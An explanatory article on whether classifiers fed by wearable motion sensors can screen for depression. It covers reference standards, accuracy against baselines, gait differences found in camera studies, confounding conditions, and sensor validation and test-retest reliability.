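# Screening for depression with wearable motion sensors: how classifiers are validated and what clinicians need before relying on them

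## Depression screening, motion sensors and how a classifier is built and scored

Depression screening with wearable motion sensors is an attempt to identify people who may be depressed from how they move. A person wears one or more small sensors, usually during a short walk. A classifier, which is a computer program fitted to recordings of earlier walkers, turns the new recording into a score, and a high enough score flags the person for a clinician to assess. Many research groups report that their classifiers sort people correctly at least 80% of the time. Whether that is a good result depends on what they counted as depression and whom they tested, because in some samples giving everyone the same answer is about as accurate.

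### What counts as depression

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Depression*, estimates that 280 million people had clinical depression in 2019, including 5% of all adults. A booklet from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), also titled *Depression*, gives the basic rule for a diagnosis. Symptoms must be present most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, and must include depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. For major depression, the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, requires five symptoms from a list of nine. The clinician also has to rule out other explanations, such as a thyroid disorder or a medication. A two-minute recording of someone walking contains none of this history and at best captures movements that tend to accompany depression.

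The phrase "detecting depression" covers several tasks besides diagnosis. Screening comes before diagnosis and looks for possible cases among people not yet suspected of having depression. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), recommends screening all adults and following every positive result with further assessment. Severity rating measures how bad the symptoms are, and monitoring tracks whether they change, for instance after treatment. A sensor might track a known patient's recovery quite well but still be useless for finding new patients, so a study of one task is weak evidence about another.

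Sensor researchers use existing instruments to decide which participants are depressed, and the instrument a study uses for this is its reference standard. The most familiar is the PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams tested in American clinics (*The PHQ-9*, 2001). Patients rate each of the nine DSM symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and the usual cut-off is 10 or more. The PHQ-8 omits the question on thoughts of death and self-harm. The CES-D has 20 items and was designed for research on symptoms in the general population, according to *Depression Assessment Tools*, a guide from the Medical University of South Carolina. The GDS-15 has 15 yes/no questions for older people.

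Clinicians use the Hamilton scale to rate the severity of depression. *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder* notes that it is not a specific diagnostic tool. Two of its items cover slowed movement and agitation, so the idea that depression shows in how people move is much older than the sensors.

A diagnostic interview comes closest to a real diagnosis. *Comparison of major depression diagnostic classification probability* distinguishes semi-structured interviews such as the SCID, in which a trained clinician can add questions and use judgement, from fully scripted ones such as the CIDI, which a lay interviewer can read out. The MINI is a very short scripted interview designed to include too many people rather than too few.

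A high score on a depression questionnaire is not a diagnosis. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) reports an American telephone survey in which 17,040 people scored at or above the cut-off of 10. Only 49.7% of them met the questionnaire's own stricter rule for major depressive disorder. If a classifier is trained on labels set by this cut-off, any errors in those labels carry over to its predictions.

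### The sensors and the walking tests

An accelerometer records linear acceleration along three axes. It also registers gravity, so it reads about 9.8 metres per second squared even when lying still. A gyroscope records how fast it is rotating about each axis, in degrees per second. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) combines the two in one small case, sometimes with a magnetometer, which works like a compass.

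Where a person wears the sensor limits what it can measure. A foot sensor clearly detects when the heel lands, a wrist sensor mostly detects arm swing, and measuring trunk rotation requires a sensor on the trunk. Boolani, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Current Feelings of Mild and Moderate to High Depression*, strapped seven IMUs to each of 133 young adults, one on each foot and wrist and one each on the lower back, breastbone and forehead. That is a lot of equipment for a clinic, and they suggest trying a smartwatch next. Renz (2025), in the master's thesis *Depression Detection Using Hearing-Aid Integrated Sensors*, used the motion sensor and microphone in a hearing aid, reasoning that many people already wear one all day.

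The gait tests are simple. In a two-minute walk, the person goes back and forth along a marked track, and in a six-minute walk, the person tries to cover as much ground as possible. In the Timed Up and Go, the person stands up from a chair, walks three metres, turns, comes back and sits down. Some laboratories use a straight ten-metre walk or a treadmill. For *Association of depressive symptoms, gait and dynamic balance with risk of falling*, a study of older adults after a fall, researchers gave people six minutes to get used to the treadmill and analysed only the final minute.

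These choices affect the data. Boolani and colleagues used a six-metre track. At an ordinary pace of about 1.2 metres a second, a person reaches the end every five seconds and turns around some twenty times in two minutes, so turning makes up a good part of the walk.

### One two-minute walk, from signal to flag

Suppose one person does this walk with sensors on the feet and breastbone, and suppose the sensors take 100 readings a second, the rate that Kim, Jung and Son, in *Interpretable digital gait biomarkers for multiclass screening*, used in their study of Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. Each axis of each sensor then yields 12,000 numbers. (The figures for this walker are invented for illustration.)

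The software first filters the signal to remove fast vibration, such as the rattle of a loose strap, and keep the slower changes that come from walking.

Next the software detects steps from the sharp spike in the foot's acceleration when the heel hits the floor. A stride is measured from one landing of a foot to the next landing of the same foot. Suppose the software finds 208 steps, or 104 strides for each foot, and the average stride takes about 1.15 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.035 seconds.

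If the software misses a single landing, it merges two strides into one of 2.3 seconds, and the walker's measured stride time variability jumps from 3% to about 10%. People who shuffle produce weaker spikes in the sensor signal, which makes their landings easier to miss. Ruder, Di Bacco and colleagues (2025) point out in *Augmenting a ResNet + BiLSTM Deep Learning Model with Clinical Mobility Data* that finding the walking in a recording is harder outside the laboratory, especially with patients, and that developers train most detection models on healthy people.

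The software then cuts the signal into windows, either at each stride or by sliding a window of fixed length along the recording. Jlassi, Emmerzaal and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods for classifying walking surfaces in *Outdoor Walking Classification Based on Inertial Measurement Unit and Foot Pressure Sensor*. With five-second windows that overlap by half, our one walk becomes 47 windows, all from the same person, which matters later. Boolani and colleagues avoided this issue by treating the full two minutes as a single unit.

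From the windows, or from the whole walk, come the features, the summary numbers that the classifier actually uses:

- Cadence is steps per minute, here 104.
- Stride time variability is the standard deviation of stride time divided by its mean, here 3%.
- Trunk rotation is the angle through which the chest turns during a stride. The software gets it by adding up the gyroscope's readings over time. Small errors add up too: a constant error of 0.1 degrees a second becomes 12 degrees after two minutes, so the software has to keep correcting the sum.

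Researchers choose such features because earlier work linked them to depression. The review *Gait in depression*, for example, reports slower walking, shorter strides and more variable stride length in depressed older people. Researchers call such a measure a digital biomarker when they propose it as an indicator of a health state. Most research teams compute far more than three features. Boolani and colleagues had 310 features from the walk and four standing balance tests, but only 22 people in their most depressed group. When there are more features than people, some features will separate the groups by chance, so the team used statistical methods to reduce the number.

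A classifier then combines the features. Boolani and colleagues tried ten kinds, among them the random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Logistic regression is easier to follow. It first puts every feature on a common scale, as standard deviations above or below the average, then multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. Say the fitted rule is

t = −1.5 − 0.6 × cadence + 0.5 × variability − 0.4 × trunk rotation

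and our walker is 0.8 below average on cadence, 1 above on variability and 0.5 below on rotation. Then t = −1.5 + 0.48 + 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.32. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−t) turns this into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.42. An average walker would get 0.18.

Someone still has to choose a threshold. Our walker is flagged at 0.3 but not at 0.5. The right threshold can't be determined from the recording, because it depends on how much worse it is to miss a depressed person than to alarm a healthy one.

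### Counting hits and misses

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its flags with the reference standard in a two-by-two table called the confusion matrix. The same arithmetic applies to a questionnaire. In a study by Kroenke and colleagues, for example, mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients without knowing their scores on the PHQ-9 questionnaire.

| | Major depression at interview | No major depression | Total |
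|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 36 | 67 | 103 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | 5 | 472 | 477 |
| Total | 41 | 539 | 580 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with major depression whom the test flags, here 36 of 41, or 88%. Specificity is the share of people without major depression whom the test does not flag, here 472 of 539, also 88%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have major depression, here 36 of 103, or 35%. Another 34 of those flagged had a milder depressive disorder, so some of the false positives did have a form of depression. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have major depression, here 472 of 477, or 99%. Both predictive values depend on how common major depression is in the group tested, which here was 7%.

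Raising the threshold increases false negatives and reduces false positives. Kroenke and colleagues found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 84% at a threshold of 9, compared with 68% and 95% at a threshold of 15.

The AUC summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds. It is the proportion of all possible pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person in which the depressed person has the higher score. The PHQ-9 had an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. A high AUC shows only that the ranking is good. Calibration is whether the scores work as probabilities, meaning that about thirty of every hundred people with a score of 0.3 should turn out to be depressed. If researchers fit a classifier to a group in which half the people are depressed and then use it in a clinic where 7% are, its scores will be far too high, however well it ranks people.

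Accuracy, the figure headlines most often report, is the share of all people classified correctly. It means very little without the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of putting everyone in the larger group. The PHQ-9 classified 508 of the 580 people correctly, or 88%. A clinician who flagged nobody would have been right about 539 of them, or 93%, but would have found none of the people with depression.

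In the gait study, Boolani and colleagues compared 84 people who reported no depressed feelings with the 22 who reported the most, so the baseline accuracy was 84 of 106, or 79.25%. For 18 of the 28 feature sets they list, the best classifier exactly matched that baseline. The highest accuracy, 84.91%, was 90 of 106 people, six more than the baseline, and it used the balance tests as well as the walk. The best result from walking alone was two people better than the baseline. Since these are the best results from ten classifiers and many feature sets, some of that margin is probably luck.

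Renz reports almost the same accuracy, 85%, from voice and movement together. The baseline was much lower, at 57%, because 12 of the 21 people were healthy. The gain over the baseline is therefore larger, but with only 21 people, each person's result changes the accuracy by nearly five percentage points.

Researchers must calculate all these classifier figures on people they did not use for fitting, since a flexible program can memorise its examples. Small studies rarely have enough people to set aside a separate test group, so they use cross-validation. They fit the classifier on part of the data, test it on the rest, and rotate until everyone has been tested. Boolani and colleagues used the extreme version, leave-one-out, which for this comparison means fitting on 105 people and testing on the one left over, 106 times. When people contribute several recordings, all of a person's recordings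 have to stay on the same side of the split, or information about the test cases leaks into the fitting. Kim and colleagues split their 196 walks from 94 people this way. Even when done correctly, cross-validation only estimates how the method would do on similar people, on the same track with the same sensors.

### Why people want such a tool, and what it would have to do

The main reason to screen for depression is that many cases are missed. USPSTF cites an estimate that only half of patients with major depression are identified, and reports that only 35% of American adults with a depressive disorder get care within a year of its onset. Flagging possible cases can help identify more patients, but it does less to get them care, especially in low- and middle-income countries, where WHO estimates that more than 75% of people with mental disorders receive no treatment.

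The other motive is distrust of self-report. Stigma can lead people to play down their symptoms on a form, and, as Renz points out, clinicians can only question people who come to see them. Boolani and colleagues think a gait test at a routine check-up might remove the bias, especially if staff described it as a health risk assessment. This suggestion is uncomfortable because people cannot agree to a depression test if they do not know they are taking one. Both studies also still relied on self-report. Renz's labels came from the PHQ-8. Boolani and colleagues asked people how strongly they felt sad, unworthy, discouraged, lonely and gloomy just before the tests, and put anyone with more than 2 points out of 20 in the "moderate–high" group. They had already excluded people with a mental illness, so their classifier detects, at most, a passing mood in healthy young adults.

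A clinic needs evidence that the classifier, with its threshold fixed in advance, works on patients like its own who have no diagnosis yet. It must flag most of those whom a diagnostic interview would find depressed, and few of the others. Acting on the flags must also leave patients better off than current practice does. Current practice is already quick. In 85% of cases, clinicians in the PHQ-9 research needed less than three minutes to review the full three-page questionnaire that includes the PHQ-9. A walking test that is no more accurate than the PHQ-9 would be worth using only if it reached people who never fill in the form or don't answer it honestly.

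## Laboratory comparisons of how depressed and non-depressed people walk

A walking test can find depression only if depression changes how people walk. Clinicians have long described such a change, which they call psychomotor slowing or retardation. A person with it moves and speaks more slowly, gestures less and shows less facial expression. The opposite, psychomotor agitation, is restless movement such as pacing. According to *Psychomotor semiology in depression*, either one counts towards a DSM diagnosis of major depression.

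Many depressed people have no psychomotor disturbance. *The neural signature of psychomotor disturbance in depression* reported it in 55% of currently depressed patients and 16% of recovered ones. The depressed group's symptoms were mild to moderate on average, and earlier studies of severe depression had found rates of 70–75%. Even a sensor that detected psychomotor change perfectly might miss almost half of the milder cases. Agitated patients may also walk faster, which would offset the slower patients in a group average.

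### What the cameras recorded

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from cameras rather than wearable sensors. *Detecting Depression Through Gait Data* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traces it back to 1982, when Sloman's group examined photographs of a single stride. Depressed patients lifted their legs, while healthy people pushed themselves forward with the foot. In 2009 Michalak and colleagues used motion capture, which reconstructs the body's movement in three dimensions. Their depressed patients walked more slowly than the controls, swung their arms less, moved up and down less, swayed more and stooped.

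In *Instrumental assessment of balance and gait in depression*, Belvederi Murri, Escelsior and colleagues (2020) reviewed 33 studies that measured posture, balance or gait with instruments. They concluded that depressed adults do worse on all three, but rated the studies as low to medium quality. They were less sure about older adults, in whom physical illness and cognitive impairment may explain part of the difference.

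Newer studies often use Microsoft's Kinect, a depth camera that estimates the positions of a walker's joints without markers on the body. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Depression Prevalence in Postgraduate Students and Its Association With Gait Abnormality*, screened 3,669 master's students with two questionnaires and filmed 43 who scored as depressed on both and 52 who scored as healthy on both. The depressed students walked more slowly, with shorter strides, less arm swing, less vertical head movement and more sway. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Hip and knee movement, step width and the time each foot spent on the ground did not differ. The study excluded students with middling scores, which makes two groups easier to tell apart.

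Wang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison between 126 patients, all diagnosed with major depression by psychiatrists, and 121 healthy controls. None of the patients had taken psychiatric drugs in the previous two weeks. The patients walked at 0.99 metres a second and the controls at 1.01, a difference that could easily be chance. Stride length hardly differed either. But the patients swung their arms about four centimetres less and held their heads differently.

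These gaps are easier to compare as effect sizes (d), which express the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Calculated from the test statistics that Wang and colleagues report, d is about 0.12 for walking speed, 0.31 for the left arm, 0.38 for the right arm and 0.51 for head posture. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The review *Gait in depression* cites this study as evidence that depressed people walk more slowly, but the study's figures don't really support that.

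Douka, Ruitenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive and motor disturbances in depression*, found no difference in gait. In two minutes, 20 depressed adults walked 126.4 metres on average and 22 controls walked 125.9. The depressed group was clearly slower at placing pegs in a board with the non-dominant hand, which indicates some psychomotor slowing. Douka and colleagues suggest that walking may be too automatic to reveal this slowing, that their participants were too young, or that slowing and agitation offset each other. With only 42 participants, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Douka and colleagues also timed the walks without measuring arm swing or posture, so their result fits quite well with that of Wang and colleagues.

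Across these studies, arm swing is a more consistent sign of depression than walking speed, the best-known sign. The camera studies provide little evidence on variability from stride to stride because they analysed so few strides. Fang and colleagues had only one or two gait cycles per recording, and Wang and colleagues analysed about 2.4 seconds of each two-minute walk. Douka and colleagues cite earlier work showing more variable gait in older depressed patients who walk while doing a second task. A wearable sensor could measure this variability better than a fixed camera because it records every stride.

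### The 2026 study of adolescents

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the largest differences, in *Contactless gait-derived features as candidate digital biomarkers of depression severity in adolescents*. They studied 119 people aged 14 to 20 at one Chinese hospital: 39 healthy controls, 41 with mild depression and 39 with moderate to severe depression. Everyone in the depressed groups met the DSM criteria and had been untreated for at least 14 days. Psychiatrists rated severity on the 17-item Hamilton scale. Each participant walked a 15.5-metre corridor twice under three depth cameras, and the researchers kept only the views from the front.

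The researchers had chosen 15 features in advance. Left arm swing tracked the Hamilton score most closely, with a rank correlation (rho) of −0.73, where −1 would mean that every higher score went with a smaller swing. Left arm swing averaged 0.87 trunk lengths in the healthy group, 0.59 in the mild group and 0.33 in the most depressed group. The correlation was −0.64 for pelvis speed, −0.63 for elbow movement and −0.55 for right arm swing. The difference between the two arms grew with severity. Cadence had a correlation of only 0.18, which was not significant after correction, and step length did not correlate more strongly.

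The correlation of −0.73 may be inflated. The groups were chosen to have very different Hamilton scores, averaging about 2, 12 and 23, which strengthens a correlation. Within the mild group, no feature had a significant relationship with the score, even before correction. Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the narrow range of scores, although left arm swing did correlate with the score (−0.49) among the healthy controls, who were not depressed and whose range was just as narrow. Movement also counts towards the Hamilton score, so a psychiatrist may give a patient a higher score for moving stiffly.

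Liu and colleagues also trained a neural network on the joint positions to sort people into the three groups. It classified 90 of the 119 people correctly (75.6%), whereas always guessing the largest group would have been right 34% of the time. It correctly identified 87% of the healthy controls and 77% of those with moderate to severe depression, but only 63% of those with mild depression. Of the 15 people with mild depression it misclassified, it labelled ten as moderate to severe and five as healthy. If the two depressed groups are combined, its results give a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 87% for detecting depression.

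The figures probably overstate how well the network would perform in a clinic. In each round of cross-validation, Liu and colleagues kept the version of the network with the best evaluation score, and they don't describe using separate data to make that choice. The controls were also older, averaging 17.1 years compared with 16.3 and 16.5 in the depressed groups. Gait changes with age, and the researchers warn that this difference, which they did not adjust for, may have inflated the accuracy.

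### Where to put the sensor

If arm swing provides much of the information about depression, a single sensor on the lower back is a poor choice, because it moves with the pelvis and at best picks up arm swing faintly through the twisting of the trunk. It could record pelvic movement, which also tracked severity in the adolescents. However, software can only estimate the speed of the pelvis from an accelerometer's readings, while a camera gets it directly from the pelvis's position. Foot sensors measure cadence very well, but cadence did badly in the adolescents.

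A wrist sensor records arm swing directly, but it is not clear which wrist to use. The left arm had the stronger correlation in the adolescents, while Wang and colleagues found a slightly larger difference in the right. Measuring the asymmetry between the arms takes two sensors. Outside the laboratory, people also carry bags, hold phones and put their hands in their pockets, all of which interfere with arm swing. A sensor on the breastbone or head is better suited to measuring posture, because an accelerometer there can measure tilt.

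Fang and colleagues' best classifier reached 87% accuracy with six upper-body features and 71% with five features of the hips, legs and feet, against a baseline of 55%. Part of that gap may arise because the Kinect camera tracks the legs less accurately than the arms. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with wearable sensors before using it to choose a sensor position.

### From a group difference to a test

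Wang and colleagues' result for right arm swing had a p-value of 0.003, which means that a gap this large would be rare if the two groups swung their arms equally. It doesn't mean that arm swing identifies depressed people, because even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough participants.

The effect size is more informative, and it converts into an AUC. Suppose arm swing follows a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread, and the averages are d standard deviations apart. Pick one depressed and one non-depressed person at random and subtract one arm swing from the other. Over many such pairs, the average difference is d and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two people add up. The chance that the depressed person has the smaller swing is therefore

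AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the right arm, 0.38 / 1.41 = 0.27, and Φ(0.27) is about 0.61, not far above chance. About 35% of the healthy controls would swing the right arm less than the average patient does.

The same assumptions give the share of depressed people a test would catch if its threshold were set to flag 10% of non-depressed people. The adolescent d in the last row follows from the group averages and the share of variance between groups that Liu and colleagues report.

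| Feature | d | AUC | Depressed people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (Wang and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.53 | 12% |
| Right arm swing (Wang and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 18% |
| Head posture (Wang and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.64 | 22% |
| Left arm swing, healthy against mild (Liu and colleagues) | 1.25 | 0.81 | 49% |

In a clinic where 70 of 1,000 patients are depressed, a test based on right arm swing would flag 13 of those 70, along with 93 people who are not depressed. The two studies in the table also disagree widely. The effect size for left arm swing was 0.31 in Wang and colleagues' diagnosed adults and four times as large in mildly depressed adolescents. Age, severity or the way each team measured the swing might explain the difference, as might chance and selection in a study at a single hospital. Only repeating the study in other adolescents would settle the question.

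Combining features can help, but ordinary gait features didn't help much here. Wang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.58 from ten of them, including speed, stride length, arm swing and posture. They reached 0.93 with 1,125 statistical summaries of the joint positions, from just 247 people. It is hard to know what information that classifier was using, because some summaries, such as the average position of a shoulder relative to the spine, depend on a person's build as well as on how they walk.

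### Other causes of the same gait

Many things besides depression make people walk slowly and stiffly. The meta-analysis *How non-specific low back pain affects gait kinematics* found very low-quality evidence that people with back pain walked about 15 centimetres a second slower than healthy people. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' patients and controls differed by 2 centimetres a second. Obesity and ordinary tiredness can also slow people down, and fatigue is itself a symptom of depression.

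Parkinson's disease is especially hard to separate from depression by gait. *Decrease in walking ability with increased functional connectivity between multiple brain areas* compared 30 patients with 22 healthy people. The patients walked more slowly (d of about 0.8) and took shorter strides, but their cadence was normal. The resemblance may have a biological basis, since the review *Reduced striatal dopamine transmission as a transdiagnostic substrate of psychomotor retardation* links slowing in both conditions to the brain's dopamine system. Antipsychotic drugs, which some people with depression take, block dopamine and can cause Parkinson-like stiffness. Belvederi Murri and colleagues found some evidence that antidepressants, by contrast, improve movement. If they do, a treated patient's sensor readings could look healthy while the patient still feels depressed.

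Other mental conditions also affect gait. Akkoc Altinok, Ohl and colleagues (2024) reviewed 55 studies in *3D-optical motion capturing examination of sensori- and psychomotor abnormalities in mental disorders* and found altered movement in schizophrenia, neurodevelopmental disorders and cognitive decline as well as in mood disorders. People who are anxious about falling walk much like depressed people, according to *Walking on the bright side*.

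A slow walk may be left over from an earlier depressive episode. In *Motor and cognitive function after unipolar depressive episodes*, people with a history of depression walked at 98 metres a minute, compared with 101 for people without one. Slow walking may also precede depression. EMJ's *Slower Walkers at Higher Risk of Depression* describes a 2026 meta-analysis in which slower walkers were roughly 20–30% more likely to develop depression later, perhaps because poor health leads to both.

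As early as 1997, the review *Psychomotor symptoms of depression* advised researchers to control for age, sex, medication, time of day and course of illness. The four recent comparisons do this only in part:

| Study | Age | Treatment | Other illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | All students aged 22–28 | Not recorded | No exclusions described |
| Wang and colleagues | Controls 3.7 years older, no adjustment | No psychiatric drugs for two weeks | No other mental disorder, no injury affecting gait |
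| Douka and colleagues | Adjusted, along with sex and education | Patients in treatment or planning it, no adjustment | No poorly controlled medical conditions |
| Liu and colleagues | Controls slightly older, no adjustment | None for 14 days | No other major mental disorder or serious physical disease |

None of the four adjusted for weight, pain or fatigue. Two weeks is also too short for some antidepressants to leave the body.

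Excluding people with other illnesses makes sense when researchers want to know whether depression itself changes gait, but it also removes the people who would be hardest to classify. Many of a family doctor's patients have bad backs or sore knees, or take several medications. A classifier trained only on depressed people and healthy ones has not been trained to distinguish depression from a bad back.

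## Studies of whether the sensors measure gait reliably

A difference in arm swing or stride is useful to a clinic only if the clinic's own sensor can measure it and produce similar results a week later. The sensor may record the motion badly, the software may compute the wrong stride time from a good recording, or the stride time may be correct but unrelated to depression.

Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) named three checks in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, and many researchers now use this framework. Verification tests the sensor by itself. For example, engineers put an accelerometer on a shaking bench and compare its readings with the bench's known acceleration. Analytical validation tests the algorithm on people, for instance by comparing walking speed from a sensor on the lower back with walking speed from motion capture. Clinical validation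 tests whether the measure identifies or tracks a condition in a defined group of patients.

A successful result at any of these steps applies only to the conditions tested. If developers validated an algorithm on healthy adults with the sensor at the waist, they still don't know how well it works at the ankle or in patients. *Methods for Analytical Validation of Novel Digital Clinical Measures* even treats an existing measure as new when it is used in a new population. By that rule, stride time needs separate validation in depressed people.

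Researchers often go straight to clinical validation. *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* found that 69% of publications on digital technologies for dementia reported clinical validation, 34% reported analytical validation, and only three papers reported verification. One reason is that many manufacturers don't share their sensors' detailed output, so nobody else can check it. Goldsack and colleagues found no specific verification standard for motion sensors, which left manufacturers and regulators to set the criteria.

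Bakker, Barge and colleagues (2025), in *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability*, added a fourth check, usability validation, which tests whether people can use the device. In a Parkinson's study they cite, tremor data were missing for half the participants because an accidental change of permissions stopped the smartwatch from sending the data. Tiredness and poor concentration are symptoms of depression, so developers of depression screening tools should expect at least as much trouble of this kind.

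### Against the cameras

In *Validity and Reliability of a Smartphone-Based Gait Assessment*, Liang, Chung and colleagues (2025) strapped a phone to the lower backs of 26 healthy young adults, who walked a ten-metre path about 30 times while sixteen cameras recorded them. The phone's step times correlated closely with the cameras' (r = 0.977), with an average error of a thousandth of a second. The correlations were only 0.10 and 0.39 for double support, the two periods in each stride when both feet are on the ground.

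The step time and double support results came from the same phone on the same walks. The algorithm placed each heel landing about 12 milliseconds too early and each toe-off, when the toes leave the ground, about 45 milliseconds too early. Step time runs from one landing to the next, so the errors cancel. Double support runs from a landing to a toe-off, which leaves an error of about 33 milliseconds in a phase that lasts only 127. This error varied a lot between people, so software could not correct it by subtracting a constant. Toe-off is gentle and leaves several small peaks in the signal, and the algorithm has to pick one.

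Dedicated sensors have the same weakness. *Concurrent Validity and Reliability of Inertial Sensor-Based Wearables* (Martínez-Pozo, Barbado and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies that compared sensors with motion capture, walkways or video in people who had had a stroke. The sensors did worst on swing time, which also depends on toe-off. For walking speed, 95% of errors were within a limit that ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 metres a second across studies. Using more sensors did not consistently improve accuracy.

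A broader review of smartphones, *Psychometric Characteristics of Smartphone-Based Gait Analyses in Chronic Health Conditions* (Bea, Chaabene and colleagues, 2025), covers 54 studies of people with long-term illnesses, almost half of them on Parkinson's disease. Correlations with the reference systems were high for speed and cadence but much less dependable for step length, where they went as low as 0.42. Agreement was also worse at home. One passage of the review gives 0.68–0.92 in clinics and 0.50–0.81 at home, while another gives 0.75–0.97 and 0.42–0.91. It isn't clear why the two sets of figures differ.

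### The same person twice

Agreement with cameras on one day doesn't show that a person will get the same result on another. To find out, researchers test people twice and calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the readings that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Any difference between one person's two readings counts as error here, whether it comes from sensor noise, a loose strap or a real change in how the person walked.

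The ICC has no units, so it doesn't tell a clinician how far off a reading might be. For that there is the standard error of measurement (SEM), where SD is the standard deviation across the people tested, and the minimal detectable change (MDC), the smallest difference between two readings that error alone would rarely produce:

SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC)

MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The √2 is there because both readings contain error, and the 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%.

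Suppose walking speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres a second and an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.9, which researchers usually call excellent. The standard error of measurement is then 0.2 × √0.1, or 0.063 metres a second, and the minimal detectable change (MDC) is about 0.175 metres a second. If a patient's measured speed rises from 1.00 to 1.15 after treatment, the increase may be only measurement error. Real figures can be worse. *Dual-task gait assessment using n-back testing during self-paced treadmill walking* reports an ICC of 0.77 for ordinary treadmill walking and an MDC of 0.217.

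Differences between depressed and healthy groups are smaller than this. Wang and colleagues' groups differed by 0.02 metres a second. In *Gait unsteadiness and fall risk in two affective disorders*, nine people with major depression averaged 1.11 metres a second and the controls 1.21. A large enough study can detect gaps like these because random errors average out over many people, but a clinician assesses one patient at a time. *Reliability of mobility measures in older medical patients with cognitive impairment* similarly concludes that a gait speed ICC of 0.86 was good enough for comparing groups of these hospital patients but not for following one of them.

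Measurement error affects screening slightly less than monitoring, because screening compares a single reading with a fixed threshold. In the worked example, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.063, or about 0.12 metres a second either way, which is still several times the difference Wang and colleagues found.

An ICC also depends on how much the participants differ from one another. If the SEM stays at 0.063 but the group is more uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC falls from 0.9 to 0.6, even though the sensor is just as precise. A high ICC from a mix of patients with mild and severe Parkinson's is therefore weak evidence that the ICC would be high among students with mild depression.

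With that caution, these are the ranges that Bea and colleagues report for smartphones:

| | Correlation with reference system | Retest ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.78–0.97 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Cadence | 0.74–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Step length | 0.42–0.90 | 0.53–0.88 |
| Gait variability | 0.56–0.87 | 0.53–0.88 |
| All measures, clinic | 0.68–0.92 | 0.75–0.95 |
| All measures, home | 0.50–0.81 | 0.53–0.90 |

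Only half of the 54 studies tested reliability. Features learned by a neural network also need this test. In *Exploring unsupervised feature extraction of IMU-based gait data in stroke rehabilitation*, the test-retest ICCs of such features ranged from 0.45 to 0.90.

### How much walking is enough

In *Test-Retest Reliability and Concurrent Validity of a Single Tri-Axial Accelerometer*, a study of older adults, four steps were enough to measure speed and cadence with an ICC of at least 0.75, but step-time variability needed 26. Liang and colleagues recommend at least 100 steps per leg.

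Another problem with variability is that the reference system can be less reliable than the sensor. When the older adults repeated the test, variability measured by the instrumented walkway had an ICC of 0.09. If a sensor disagrees with the walkway on this measure, the sensor may not be at fault, and Goldsack and colleagues warn against using a pressure mat as the reference for it. A person's variability may also change from one walk to the next. *Test-retest reliability of stride time variability while dual tasking* found low reliability even between two consecutive walks, although average stride time was reliable, and suggests that normal biological variation explains this.

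Gait measurements improve with longer walks and repeated trials. *The reliability and validity of gait speed with different walking pace* (2016) reports an ICC of 0.72 over four metres and 0.90 over the longest course for women over 70 walking at their normal pace. *Evaluation of the validity and reliability of the 10-meter walk test* found that averaging three trials of a phone-timed ten-metre walk raised the correlation with the reference from 0.86 to 0.96.

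The most discouraging figures come from mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease tested themselves at home on their own iPhones. In *Exploring Test-Retest Reliability and Longitudinal Stability of Digital Biomarkers for Parkinson Disease*, Sahandi Far, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) computed 423 gait features from ten seconds of walking. Among the features that differed between the groups, even the most reliable averaged an ICC of only 0.13 between tests an hour apart, and 0.07 after a month. By contrast, *Characterization of Walking in Mild Parkinson's Disease* reported ICCs of 0.75 or more for 39 of 41 features when people with Parkinson's walked for six minutes wearing one sensor.

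The difference between the two studies' results can't be attributed to the home setting alone, because the studies also differed in other ways. One used ten seconds of walking and the other six minutes, and many of the mPower patients tested themselves both before and after taking medication, which can change how they walk. Still, a screening app would be much more like mPower than like the other study.

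### What the noise costs

Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with anything else. If r is the correlation that perfect measurement would give, researchers should expect to observe

r × √(reliability of the gait measure × reliability of the depression score)

These calculations assume that the depression score has no error; the section on labels covers the errors it does have. If the ICC is 0.13, a true correlation of 0.5 is multiplied by the square root of the ICC, 0.36, and shrinks to 0.18. The difference between two groups, d, shrinks by the same factor if the ICC describes people within each group. The last column uses the conversion from d to AUC in the previous section.

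| ICC | A true correlation of 0.5 becomes | A true d of 0.8 becomes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

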